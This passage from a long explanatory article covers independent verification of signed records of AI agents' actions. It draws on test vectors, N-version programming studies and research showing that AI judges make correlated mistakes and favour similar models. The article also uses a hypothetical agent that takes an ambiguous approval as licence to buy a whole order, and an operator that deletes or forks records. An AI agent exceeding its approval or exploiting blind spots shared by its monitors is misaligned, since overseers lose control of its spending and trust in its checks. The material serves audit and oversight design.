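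One of the five genuine vectors is a chain of two records. Msebenzi added it because a checker that examines each record separately would pass all the other vectors. But the correct verdict on this chain is "valid", and a checker that ignores the links between records will also return "valid". Msebenzi also publishes the expected hash and signature for each genuine record, so a programmer can compare intermediate results. Someone who compares only the verdicts could still release a checker with either gap.

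The minimum set in Farley's draft has a similar weakness. Its only must-fail vector is an altered proof for a revealed field, so it has none with a bad signature or a broken chain. Farley publishes more must-fail vectors separately, including some for receipts that supply their own key. Sahu's "mallory" example covers more in a single file, because it tests both signatures and links.

A better set would isolate one check at a time. To make a record that is wrong only in its link, somebody has to write a false link and then sign the entry correctly, which takes a private key. Msebenzi publishes the secret from which anyone can derive the test key, so outsiders can make such records themselves. For Calder's format, the hospital association could publish these:

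| Altered test record | Check that a checker needs in order to reject it reliably |
|---|---|
| The last entry has another entry's signature | Signatures |
| The last entry has a valid signature but the wrong stored hash | Links |
| The approval gives two amounts, and the signature covers the second | Repeated names |
| The reference number ends in 3, and the signature covers one ending in 2 | Numbers too large to store exactly |

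Rejecting bad records doesn't alone prove that a checker works, because a program that crashes on every file also accepts nothing. *Agent Accountability* (Mih, 2026) sets out rules for testing the tests. A test set must contain both genuine records and records that the checker must reject. For every kind of defect, the testers also remove the condition that the test depends on and confirm that the result changes. If it doesn't, the test was never measuring that condition.

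Tests sometimes contain mistakes. In August, Mih and Sokolov reported fixing their own testing software, which had one must-fail condition reversed and mishandled repeated names and the number −0. These faults could have let it certify a vector as passing for the wrong reason.

### Eleven implementations from four organisations

Programmers often take several working implementations as a sign that a specification is clear. Farley lists eleven, but eight come from ScopeBlind and Veritas Acta, two names for Farley's own organisation. The other three come from Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business AWS, and Sigstore, a Linux Foundation project.

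Those three do different jobs. Microsoft's toolkit reads and validates receipts that other software has issued. AWS's component evaluates access policies and doesn't handle receipts directly. Sigstore runs a transparency log that can show when a receipt existed. So of the four organisations on the list, one issues receipts and two have software that checks them. A reviewer would still need to find out whether Microsoft's toolkit checks receipts with its own code or ScopeBlind's. Msebenzi's checker, which exposed the contradictions, isn't on the list.

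ScopeBlind's own checker may still be good enough for Calder's dispute. ScopeBlind has no stake in whether the hospital approved €4,000 or €40,000, so the reviewer can use its checker to avoid relying on Calder. But she then depends on ScopeBlind's reading of its own specification, and if Calder's recording software also came from ScopeBlind, the two programs may share code.

*Long-Term, Crypto-Agile Preservation of Authorization Evidence (EP-EVIDENCE-RECORD)* (Schrock, 2026) describes three checkers, written in JavaScript, Python and Go, that must agree on a shared set of vectors. All three are in one code repository, and Schrock calls them a consistency check across languages, "not clean-room independent implementations". In a clean-room implementation, the programmer works from the specification without seeing the existing code.

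Schrock's arrangement can still catch faults. JavaScript and Python treat large numbers differently, so running the same vectors through both may reveal a rule that depends on the language. It is much less likely to reveal a sentence in the specification that an outsider would misunderstand. Of the three versions, only the JavaScript one can check two features that Schrock added in July.

Msebenzi similarly admits that its two programs are "not two independent parties". One generates the six vectors and the other recomputes every published value, but both come in the same bundle. A separate set of vectors has better support, because an outside author worked out the expected values from the specifications without running Msebenzi's software, and a canonical-form library by another author gave the same results. Nobody has yet shown that two independent programs can produce identical signed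 records for the same action. Msebenzi names this demonstration as the next milestone.

### Two programs that mostly disagreed

Separately written programs sometimes agree at the first attempt. At the Vienna hackathon, Karthik Rampalli's company Glyphzero and a second team computed a hash for the same delegation record, which states who authorised an agent to act. Each team used its own RFC 8785 software, and they had agreed on nothing about byte order beyond RFC 8785. Mih and Sokolov report that the hashes matched. They add that the match did not test the canonical form they later withdrew, because the record contained no empty fields.

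Mih describes a less successful run, in which two independently written programs agreed on only a minority of a shared set of vectors. The testers traced each disagreement either to a stated rule or to a condition that neither side had written down.

In Mih's example of how such disagreements arise, an outside program applied plain RFC 8785 and SHA-256, while the reference method also left certain fields out of the hash, removed empty fields, and rejected numbers that different programs might store differently. The outside program could match the reference only on records where none of those steps mattered. The rules on empty fields and numbers were also part of the canonical form that Mih and Sokolov withdrew 18 days after the date on Mih's draft.

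Programs that seldom agree on test vectors may still agree on most real records, because test authors choose awkward cases on purpose. In Mih and Sokolov's survey, by contrast, 191 of the 203 records came out the same with or without the extra step. Agreement by luck is more worrying, since two checkers might return the same verdict on a hundred ordinary payments and differ on the first one with an empty note.

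For this reason, Mih treats an unexpected match as seriously as an unexpected mismatch. If one program is supposed to remove empty fields and the other to keep them, but both produce the same hash for a record with an empty field, at least one program isn't doing what its author believes.

### Sharing no code with the recording software

*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium site by the developer of a recording tool called Vaara, argues that there must be a second checker, written from scratch, that shares no code with the software that produces the receipts. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act deals with record-keeping by high-risk AI systems. The post points out that outsiders usually ask for such records in a dispute, when they have least reason to believe the operator. If only the tool that made a receipt can check it, they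 still have to trust the tool's maker.

Suppose, for example, that Calder's recording software has a fault that drops the amount whenever it computes the canonical form, so the signatures don't cover the amount. A checker that reuses that code will drop the amount too, and will accept the approval after somebody changes €4,000 to €40,000. A checker with its own code will include the amount, get a different result and reject the first genuine receipt. Calder's programmers would then find the fault before any dispute began.

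The Vaara developer supplies such a checker, a single file that uses two public libraries and nothing from the recording tool. A reviewer should ask whether the recording tool uses the same libraries, because a fault in a shared library would affect both programs.

The same person also wrote both, so the checker can expose a slip in the recording tool's code but is less likely to expose a gap in the specification, for the same reason that Farley's checker probably didn't. The developer has published the canonical form, the receipt format and the test vectors, so somebody else can write a third checker without asking permission. Those documents matter more than the supplied program to a reviewer who distrusts the developer.

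### Swiss internet voting

Swiss rules on internet voting have covered separate checking software for more than a decade. The voting system mixes the encrypted votes so that nobody can link a vote to a voter, then decrypts and counts them. At each step it produces a mathematical proof that it hasn't changed any votes. Auditors check the proofs with a separate program, usually called a verifier.

For the strictest class of system, the Federal Chancellery's 2013 ordinance required auditors to examine the proofs in a procedure that others could observe. They had to use technical aids that were independent of the rest of the system and isolated from it. This requirement covers how auditors run the program and doesn't by itself require that someone other than the system's developer write it. Swiss Post, which supplies the current voting system, also wrote a verifier for it and publishes the verifier's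 source code and a detailed specification, so outsiders can inspect the program or write their own.

Examiners have found that proofs can pass when they shouldn't. In 2019 Swiss Post released the source code of an earlier system made by the Spanish company Scytl. Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague found two serious faults in it. The first was in the mixing step, which relied on numbers that the system was supposed to choose at random, though the proof didn't show that it had. Someone who chose the numbers in a special way could replace votes during mixing and still produce a proof that the verifier accepted.

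The second fault resembles the omissions in AIVS. The decryption proof depended on a hash that left out some of the values the proof was about, so a dishonest authority could adjust those values afterwards. Lewis, Pereira and Teague showed that the authority could turn valid votes into nonsense, which nobody would count, and still supply a proof that passed.

A second verifier that computed the hash the same way would also have accepted the false proof. The researchers found the fault by asking whether the hash covered everything it needed to. A programmer writing a new checker might ask the same question, but someone who only compares the verdicts of two finished programs would have no reason to.

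### Lean's separate kernels

Mathematicians have a more developed version of the same arrangement in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. People and AI models find proofs with large, complicated programs. Nobody has to trust those programs, because they must write out each proof in full for a much smaller program called the kernel, which checks that every step follows from Lean's rules.

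A fault in Lean's main kernel, which its developers wrote in C++, could still let a false theorem through, so other people have written their own kernels. Mario Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean in Lean itself, and Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in Rust. An export tool saves a finished proof as a plain file, which an outside kernel can read without running the rest of Lean. Bailey also wrote a guide to building a kernel, so the next programmer doesn't have to work from existing code alone.

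Lean's kernel can accept an AI-written proof that doesn't solve the problem a mathematician posed. The AI model might prove a slightly different theorem, or assume an extra axiom that makes the problem trivial. Lean code can also change Lean's list of accepted theorems while it runs, and might add a theorem that the kernel never checked.

Lean users have separate tools for these problems. The tool lean4checker rechecks the stored theorems and definitions with the kernel. Another tool, comparator, takes a statement that a person has written and approved, and checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement using only permitted axioms. A person still has to read the statement, but it may be a few lines long even when the proof runs to many thousands.

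The designers of a record format could copy much of this. They could define a plain export file, keep the checking rules few enough for one person to implement, and publish a guide for outsiders. A tool like comparator would also help a reviewer. Before looking at Calder's record, she could write down the disputed claim, that the hospital approved €40,000 for infusion pumps, and have the checker report whether a signed entry contains exactly those details.

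A Lean proof contains everything a correct kernel needs to decide whether the theorem follows from the axioms. But Calder's record contains only Calder's account of what the buyer approved, so no checker can settle the dispute from the file alone.

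## Whether two checkers make the same mistakes

Suppose the reviewer has two checkers, written by different programmers from the same specification, and accepts a record only if both pass it. An altered record then gets through only if both checkers miss the alteration, which should be rare unless they tend to miss the same records.

### The joint miss rate

Let p be the share of altered records that each checker misses. If the misses are independent, an altered record that gets past one checker is no more likely than any other to get past the second, so both checkers miss p² of the altered records. With p = 5%, that is 0.25%, or 25 out of every 10,000.

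If the misses tend to coincide, the share is higher. The correlation r measures how strongly they coincide. It is 0 for independent misses and 1 for two checkers that miss exactly the same records. For two checkers with the same miss rate, the share that both miss is

p² + r·p(1 − p)

With p = 0.05 and r = 0.3, this gives 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475 = 0.01675, or about 1.7%. That is much lower than the 5% of altered records that one checker would miss, but about seven times what a reviewer who assumed independence would expect.

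If two checkers both miss an error in a record, comparing their verdicts can't reveal it. Each verdict is only pass or fail, so two wrong verdicts on the same record always match. By contrast, two programs that calculate a quantity might both be wrong but give different numbers, which would alert someone.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Long before AI agents existed, engineers hoped that two programs that each fail with probability p would fail together with probability p². In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and a system runs all the versions and compares their outputs. Airbus used two programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways also used two programs around Gothenburg and turned signals red when their outputs differed.

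Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. It tests 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size, and produces 241 true-or-false results.

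The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each got 15 worked examples, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different 200 for every program so that one set of tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already undergone several million tests.

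The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times:

| Versions that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Some overlap would occur by chance. To work out how much, write pᵢ for the failure rate of version i. If the versions fail independently, the chances that none fails, that exactly one fails and that two or more fail on a given input are

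P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)
P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]
P = 1 − P₀ − P₁

Over a million inputs, this predicts about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). With n for the number of inputs and K for the observed number of joint failures, Knight and Leveson calculated

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

Chance alone would push z above 2.33 only 1% of the time. They got 100.51 and rejected independence.

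The same table implies a figure more useful to a reviewer with two checkers, which is that two versions picked at random failed together on about 13 of the million inputs. A single version failed on about 700 on average, so if failures had been independent, fewer than one joint failure would have been expected. Adding a second version therefore cut failures by a factor of more than 50, compared with more than 1,000 under independence. This corresponds to an r of only about 0.02 in the formula above. When failures are rare, even a very small correlation can account for nearly all joint failures.

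The shared faults were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a line by looking at the angle between them, but forgot that this angle can be either 0° or 180°. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version also failed in all 37 of those cases. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson analysed appeared in programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of these mistakes.

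### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped invent N-version programming, rejected the result, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They called the working methods of the student programmers in the experiment casual and the testing inadequate, and argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a six-version UCLA study in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, only one pair of which was identical.

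About five years after the first results, Knight and Leveson answered the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They reported that their versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, which was lower than any failure rate published for a UCLA experiment, and that students had tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests. They argued that counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail independently, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not published the failure data needed to test independence. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the six teams little room to write different programs.

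The strongest part of the reply is a replication. A NASA-led group that included Kelly tested 20 versions of another program and also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently.

The critics were partly right about the development process, though. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, credit later work by Cai and colleagues with showing that better training, a stable specification and a cleaner development process can greatly reduce joint failures. In Knight and Leveson's own data, taking a majority vote among three versions lowered the average failure rate from 0.07% to 0.004%, and they did not claim that extra versions were useless.

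### Why hard inputs cause shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) explains how programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, and nearly all programmers find the same ones hard.

For each input x, let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on it. Two programmers who work separately both fail on x with a chance of θ(x)², so on any one input their failures really are independent. The average of θ over all inputs is p. But the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ², which is larger than p² whenever θ varies:

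average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

This form of the result comes from Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*. Setting it equal to the joint-miss formula gives

r = variance of θ / (p(1 − p))

So r is 0 only if every input is equally hard. In an invented example, 10% of altered records are hard to check because they repeat a field name or contain a very large number:

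| Altered records | Share of all altered records | One checker misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 41% | 16.8% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 1.7% |

The two checkers' misses are independent within each of the first two rows, but the overall figures match those of two checkers with an r of 0.3.

Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could capture all this, and the table supports them, since no record in it has a 1.7% chance of getting past both checkers. An operator who wanted to deceive the reviewer also wouldn't choose an alteration at random. If Calder knew which alterations were hard to detect, the chance of getting one past both checkers would be 16.8%.

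Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to programmers who have to use different methods, as Popov and Littlewood explain. A problem that is hard with one method may be easy with another. Suppose each checker misses 41% of a different tenth of the altered records and 1% of the rest. Each still misses 5% overall, but both miss the same record only 0.09% of the time, compared with 0.25% if their misses were independent. JavaScript and Python differ in this way on very large numbers, but using two languages doesn't guarantee this result, because a programmer can misread a specification whichever language they program in.

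### When AI models write both checkers

A reviewer can now ask an AI model to write a second checker, which removes much of the cost that kept N-version programming rare. But the hospital association may also have used a model to write the first checker, in which case the two could make the same mistakes.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and asked each for one version in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those 48 never failed on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

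That ratio understates the overlap, because it counts an input once no matter how many versions fail on it. Ron and colleagues also compared versions in pairs. In 146 pairs, the two versions were written in different languages and both had failures. In 81 of those pairs, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the coding agent didn't prevent this either. Most of the failures came from two conditions that involve the smallest circle around three points. Many models instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. Others compared angles differently from the reference program, because the specification was ambiguous.

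Voting still helped because it removed mistakes that only one version made, though it kept those that many versions shared. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three versions and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. The worst single version failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst group.

One missile program from the 1980s may not be typical. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three ways of wording the request. They measured how much of the improvement expected from independent programs a majority vote actually delivered:

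effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of its members)

Effectiveness was 0.43 for groups of three programs and 0.44 for groups of five. Groups of five raised the average share of problems solved correctly from 0.88 to 0.91, whereas independent programs would have reached about 0.95. When one model wrote every program in a group, effectiveness fell below 0.3. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

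Almeida and colleagues studied the reviewer's rule, under which a pair of programs fails only if both fail. They generated up to 2,000 programs with each of 14 models for three old contest problems, and compared them with programs that people had submitted before AI models could write code. Pairing programs improved reliability, especially when the two came from different sources, such as a person and a model. The size of the gain depended on the problem and the language. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) similarly reports that, among ten models from five families, even small models solved some problems that the largest ones couldn't.

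When the same model writes a checker and its test vectors, the checker can pass every test and still be wrong. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou (2026) found that when a model writes tests after writing faulty code, the tests often repeat the code's mistakes and detect far fewer faults than tests the model writes independently.

A reviewer who wants two AI-written checkers should therefore get them from different models, and take the test vectors from somebody who hasn't seen either program. Pairing an AI-written checker with one that a person wrote without AI would be better still, if she can find one. She should also look closely at the specification, since Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared mistakes to it.

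### AI judges

Some checks require judgment. Suppose the hospital's buyer sent Calder's agent the message "Go ahead with the pumps, starting with the trial batch," and the agent bought the whole order. A program can confirm that nobody has changed the message, but deciding whether the purchase matched what the buyer wanted requires interpreting it. Operators and reviewers with thousands of such records often give this work to an AI model, known as an AI judge.

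Two judges can misread the same sentence in the same way. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

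Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different developers, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face after allowing for other differences. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them match other models' mistakes. On HELM, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average shared wrong answers about 5 percentage points more often.

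Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if they are independent, so raw agreement makes accurate models look alike. Goel and colleagues subtract the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

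The observed agreement also reflects which wrong answers the models gave and how confident they were. By this measure, more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Adding judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. For k judges with an average correlation of r, the number of independent votes they are worth is

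k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.39 between their errors, nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, so a unanimous verdict isn't proof.

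Kohli chose many items that people disagree about, and an agent's record may be clearer. But other tasks show similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which three different companies developed, and reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, which would affect these figures.

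### Whether judges favour models like themselves

An AI judge might also be too generous to a model that resembles it. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. The largest Qwen2.5 model they used marked a much smaller Qwen2.5 model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct, although the small Qwen model scored lower than the Llama model on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41% versus 51%).

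Shared mistakes can produce this result without any favouritism. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated less accurate models for this reason, particularly models from the same developer as the judge.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tried to separate judges' favouritism towards their own model family from the quality of the answers. Judges from four open-weight families compared pairs of answers, making 9,312 judgments, and no judge saw its own answers. A judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better, so the researchers took one family's answers at a time and compared the support they got from different judges. Answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family, with a range of 3.4 to 8.4 points across the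 four families. By this measure, the Qwen and Yi judges were equally biased, at 7.6 points each. Comparing each judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers had made the Qwen judge seem heavily biased and the Yi judge not at all.

Much of the effect seems to come from familiar wording. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to it per token, and controlling for predictability reduced the measured effect by 61%. The order of the answers also affected the verdicts, which reversed in 55.4% of cases when Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers.

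Other experiments have found no such preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models judged sets of rules for a story, chosen from a common list so the wording gave no clue to who had chosen them. The models' preference for their own choices disappeared, but it returned when a label named the supposed author, whether or not the label was true. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no significant same-family effect for three model families, and *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test that uses leading models as judges, shows no strong pattern either.

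Chae and colleagues' result fits with Awuni and colleagues', since removing the wording should remove any preference for familiar wording. The other two results are harder to reconcile with Awuni and colleagues', because the judges in those studies read ordinary answers. Awuni and colleagues tested older models, and newer judges may be less biased. The evidence for shared mistakes is much more consistent than the evidence for favouritism.

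### When operator and reviewer use the same developer's models

Calder might run an AI judge over its agent's actions before anyone outside sees them, and correct the problems it finds. The reviewer's judge then has to catch what Calder's judge missed. If each judge misses a share p of the bad actions, the reviewer's judge misses this share of the ones that got past Calder's:

p + r(1 − p)

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI judges that check product labels for online shops, provides values for r. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. With p = 5%, those values give:

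| The two judges | r | Both miss, of all bad actions | Reviewer's judge misses, of those Calder's missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| Different families | 0.34 | 1.9% | 37% |
| Same family | 0.53 | 2.8% | 55% |

None of these studies tested agents' records, for which the percentages would be different. But the comparison suggests that choosing another developer's model makes a reviewer's check somewhat more independent, though still far from fully independent. A new prompt for the same model would probably add even less. *SynthAVE* used 21 combinations of model and prompt, which were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

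The agent may also run on a model from the same family. If it took "starting with the trial batch" as permission to buy everything, a closely related judge may read the message the same way and find nothing wrong.

The reviewer can take some easy precautions. She can remove the names of models from what the judge reads, because those labels can affect its judgment, and leave out the agent's own explanation when the facts are enough. If the judge compares two accounts, she can run it again with the order reversed. She should also try it on a few dozen old cases that people have already decided, mixed with the new ones, to see how often it is wrong. For one disputed payment of €40,000, she can read the message herself.

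### What to compute and what to judge

A reviewer who uses both ordinary checkers and AI judges needs to keep their results separate. Mih draws a "determinism boundary" between what every checker must compute identically and what somebody has to decide.

Mih treats the computed side of checking as a function with four inputs: the bytes of the records, a list of which records a case needs and how to combine their results, the definitions of any rules that compare one record with another, and fixed versions of the vocabularies the records use. Two checkers that get identical inputs must return identical results, including any refusal to give a verdict. An AI model's output can't enter the calculation while a checker is running, because the model might answer differently the next time.

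In Calder's case, the boundary might look like this:

| Question | How to settle it |
|---|---|
| Does the payment refer to this approval? | Compute the approval's hash and compare it with the one in the payment |
| Did the person who approved the purchase have authority over the hospital's budget? | Compare the identifiers in two records, after someone has defined which identifiers count as a match |
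| Was the payment within the approved amount? | Compare two numbers, after someone has written the rule |
| Did "starting with the trial batch" permit the full order? | Judgment |

The middle two questions are matters of judgment until somebody writes down a rule for calculating the answer. Mih requires a written rule before any question of meaning can affect the result. Words must also have a registered meaning. If the hospital's system records an approval as "trial only" and nobody has registered what that means in the shared vocabulary, a checker may not count it as permission.

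An AI model's opinion can still be part of the evidence. The reviewer could have a judge read the buyer's message, then store its answer as a signed record. Every checker could confirm what the judge answered, but not whether the answer was right. Mih also lets models suggest test cases if the fixed rules determine the expected result. If the rules don't cover a case, the testers must drop it instead of asking a model for the expected result.

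The draft leaves some of this unfinished, including the format of the list of records a case needs. But it requires a signed result to identify that list and the vocabularies by their hashes. If Calder and the hospital got different verdicts, they could first compare the hashes to check whether they had used the same list and vocabularies.

Fixed rules prevent checkers from disagreeing, but every checker that follows a rule repeats the rule's mistakes, such as leaving fields out of the hash in AIVS. If the rule for amounts ignores currencies, every checker that applies it correctly will accept a payment of 4,000 pounds against an approval for 4,000 euros. For that mistake r is 1, so adding more checkers that follow the same rule would not help catch it.

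## Checking the records: keys, missing entries and the verdict

The reviewer now has one or two checkers that Calder never touched, but the record and the public key in the parcel still come from Calder. She needs a copy of the key from another source. She then has to check whether any receipts are missing, look for records that Calder didn't write, and report her result without claiming more than she tested.

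### Getting the key from outside the record

Anyone can create a pair of keys in less than a second. A Calder clerk who doesn't have the company's private key can therefore change the approval, create a new pair of keys, sign all three receipts again, and put the new public key in the parcel. An independent checker that uses this public key will find three valid signatures and two intact links, but this shows only that whoever signed the receipts had the matching private key.

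Farley's Acta draft, *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, forbids a checker to accept a key that arrives inside a receipt unless a trusted outside source confirms it. Anyone who can write the receipt can also choose the key. Farley calls a signature checked with such a key "strictly worse than no signature at all", because it gives false assurance. A reviewer who reads "signature valid" may not look for the other evidence she would know to seek if the file were unsigned. The same reasoning applies to a key sent in a separate file alongside the receipt.

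Farley accepts keys from four kinds of source, in this order of preference:

- a list of keys at a web address that the reviewer can tie to the issuer, for example through the website's security certificate
- a DID document, a published identity file that comes with its own method of proving who controls it
- a key that the person running the checker has stored in its settings
- a standard address on the issuer's own website, if the reviewer can confirm whose website it is

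These sources work well against a clerk or an outsider who forges records in Calder's name. They are weaker in a dispute with Calder itself, because Calder controls its own website. It could create a new key in May, rewrite the March record with it, and publish the new key as if it had always been there. A copy of the key from before the dispute is better, such as one printed in the hospital's contract or saved by another customer. The reviewer should compare the whole key, because the identifier Farley recommends includes only its first 12 characters.

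An old copy of the key also makes it harder for Calder to disown a receipt, but it doesn't stop Calder from rewriting the record with the genuine private key.

Msebenzi puts a fingerprint of the public key inside the signed part of each record, along with an optional web address for the key. The checker must compare the fingerprint with the key it obtained before it tests the signature. This detects a later swap of the key at that address, but a forger who writes a whole new record can include the fingerprint and address of their own key. Unless the reviewer tells the checker which key to expect, a "valid" result means only that the record is consistent with the key presented.

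The address may also be unsafe, since it comes from a file nobody has verified yet and could point to a machine inside the reviewer's own network. Msebenzi therefore restricts checkers to encrypted web addresses on the public internet and allows them at most one redirect, within the same site.

### Receipts missing from the end

Calder's record has three receipts. Suppose the agent actually wrote five that day:

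| Receipt | Contents | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| E₁ | Request for the hospital's approval | none |
| E₂ | The hospital's approval | H(E₁) |
| E₃ | Payment of €40,000 to the supplier | H(E₂) |
| E₄ | Message from the buyer: "I only approved the trial batch" | H(E₃) |
| E₅ | The agent's request to the supplier for a refund | H(E₄) |

If Calder deletes E₃, the link from E₄ fails because E₄ contains H(E₃). But if Calder deletes E₄ and E₅ instead, every remaining signature and link passes, and the reviewer would never learn that the buyer objected the same day or that Calder's own agent tried to get the money back.

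Numbering the receipts doesn't solve this. Msebenzi and Emirdag both number their entries and have the checker reject a gap, but a record that runs 0, 1, 2 has no gap. Dogru (2026), in *Disclosure Evidence*, points out that a running count only repeats the position of receipts that are still there. The reviewer needs a total, preferably with the final hash, from somewhere outside the file:

Received from Calder: 3 receipts, final hash H(E₃)
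Held elsewhere: 5 receipts, final hash H(E₅)

The counts show that two receipts are missing. The hash is necessary because Calder has the private key and could replace E₄ and E₅ with two harmless receipts. The count would then be 5 again, but the final hash would differ.

Msebenzi lets the operator end a record with a checkpoint, a separately signed entry that gives the number of receipts and the last hash. The checkpoint can reveal that receipts were lost during an upload. But an operator who deletes receipts can also delete the checkpoint, and the shorter file still passes because the checkpoint is optional. The operator could also sign a new checkpoint for the remaining receipts.

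Farley writes that a count constrains the operator only once it is stored where the operator can't change it. Without such a count, the checker must not call the record complete, and should report that it tested only integrity. Some checkers let the user type in the expected number of receipts, but Dogru warns that an auditor who holds only the receipts can get this number only from the operator.

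### Two histories and a witness

An operator can also keep two complete records of the same day. Suppose Calder sends the reviewer a record in which the hospital approved €40,000. It sends its insurer another, in which the hospital approved €4,000 and the agent overspent by mistake. Calder then tries to collect the money from both. Each record has three receipts, genuine signatures and intact links, so neither reader can find anything wrong alone. Comparing the final hashes would reveal the difference, but the two readers may not know about each other.

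A witness makes that comparison possible without bringing them together. Zorz describes a witness as a party outside the operator's control that periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. The reviewer and the insurer can each ask the witness for its March figures, and at most one of the two records will match those figures. The witness doesn't need to see the receipts, so Calder can keep its other customers' prices private.

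How much a witness helps the reviewer depends on how it is set up. If the witness stores a hash at noon and at six, and the buyer objects at two, Calder has four hours to delete E₄ and E₅ before anyone outside holds a hash that covers them. Calder could also use a different witness for each history, so customers should have the witness named in their contracts before any dispute begins. Publishing the witness's hashes in a transparency log makes them easier for readers to compare, provided the readers have ruled out a split view of the log.

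Zorz notes that a witness the operator runs proves nothing to a customer. Kuan, who wrote halo-record, plans to fund the project with a hosted witness service. If operators pay for such a service, a reviewer should ask how much of its income comes from the operator under review.

A witness's hash also does not show whether the receipts are true. Msebenzi forbids operators to describe a record as "third-party attested" merely because they put its latest hash in a public log.

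### What Hugging Face could recover in July 2026

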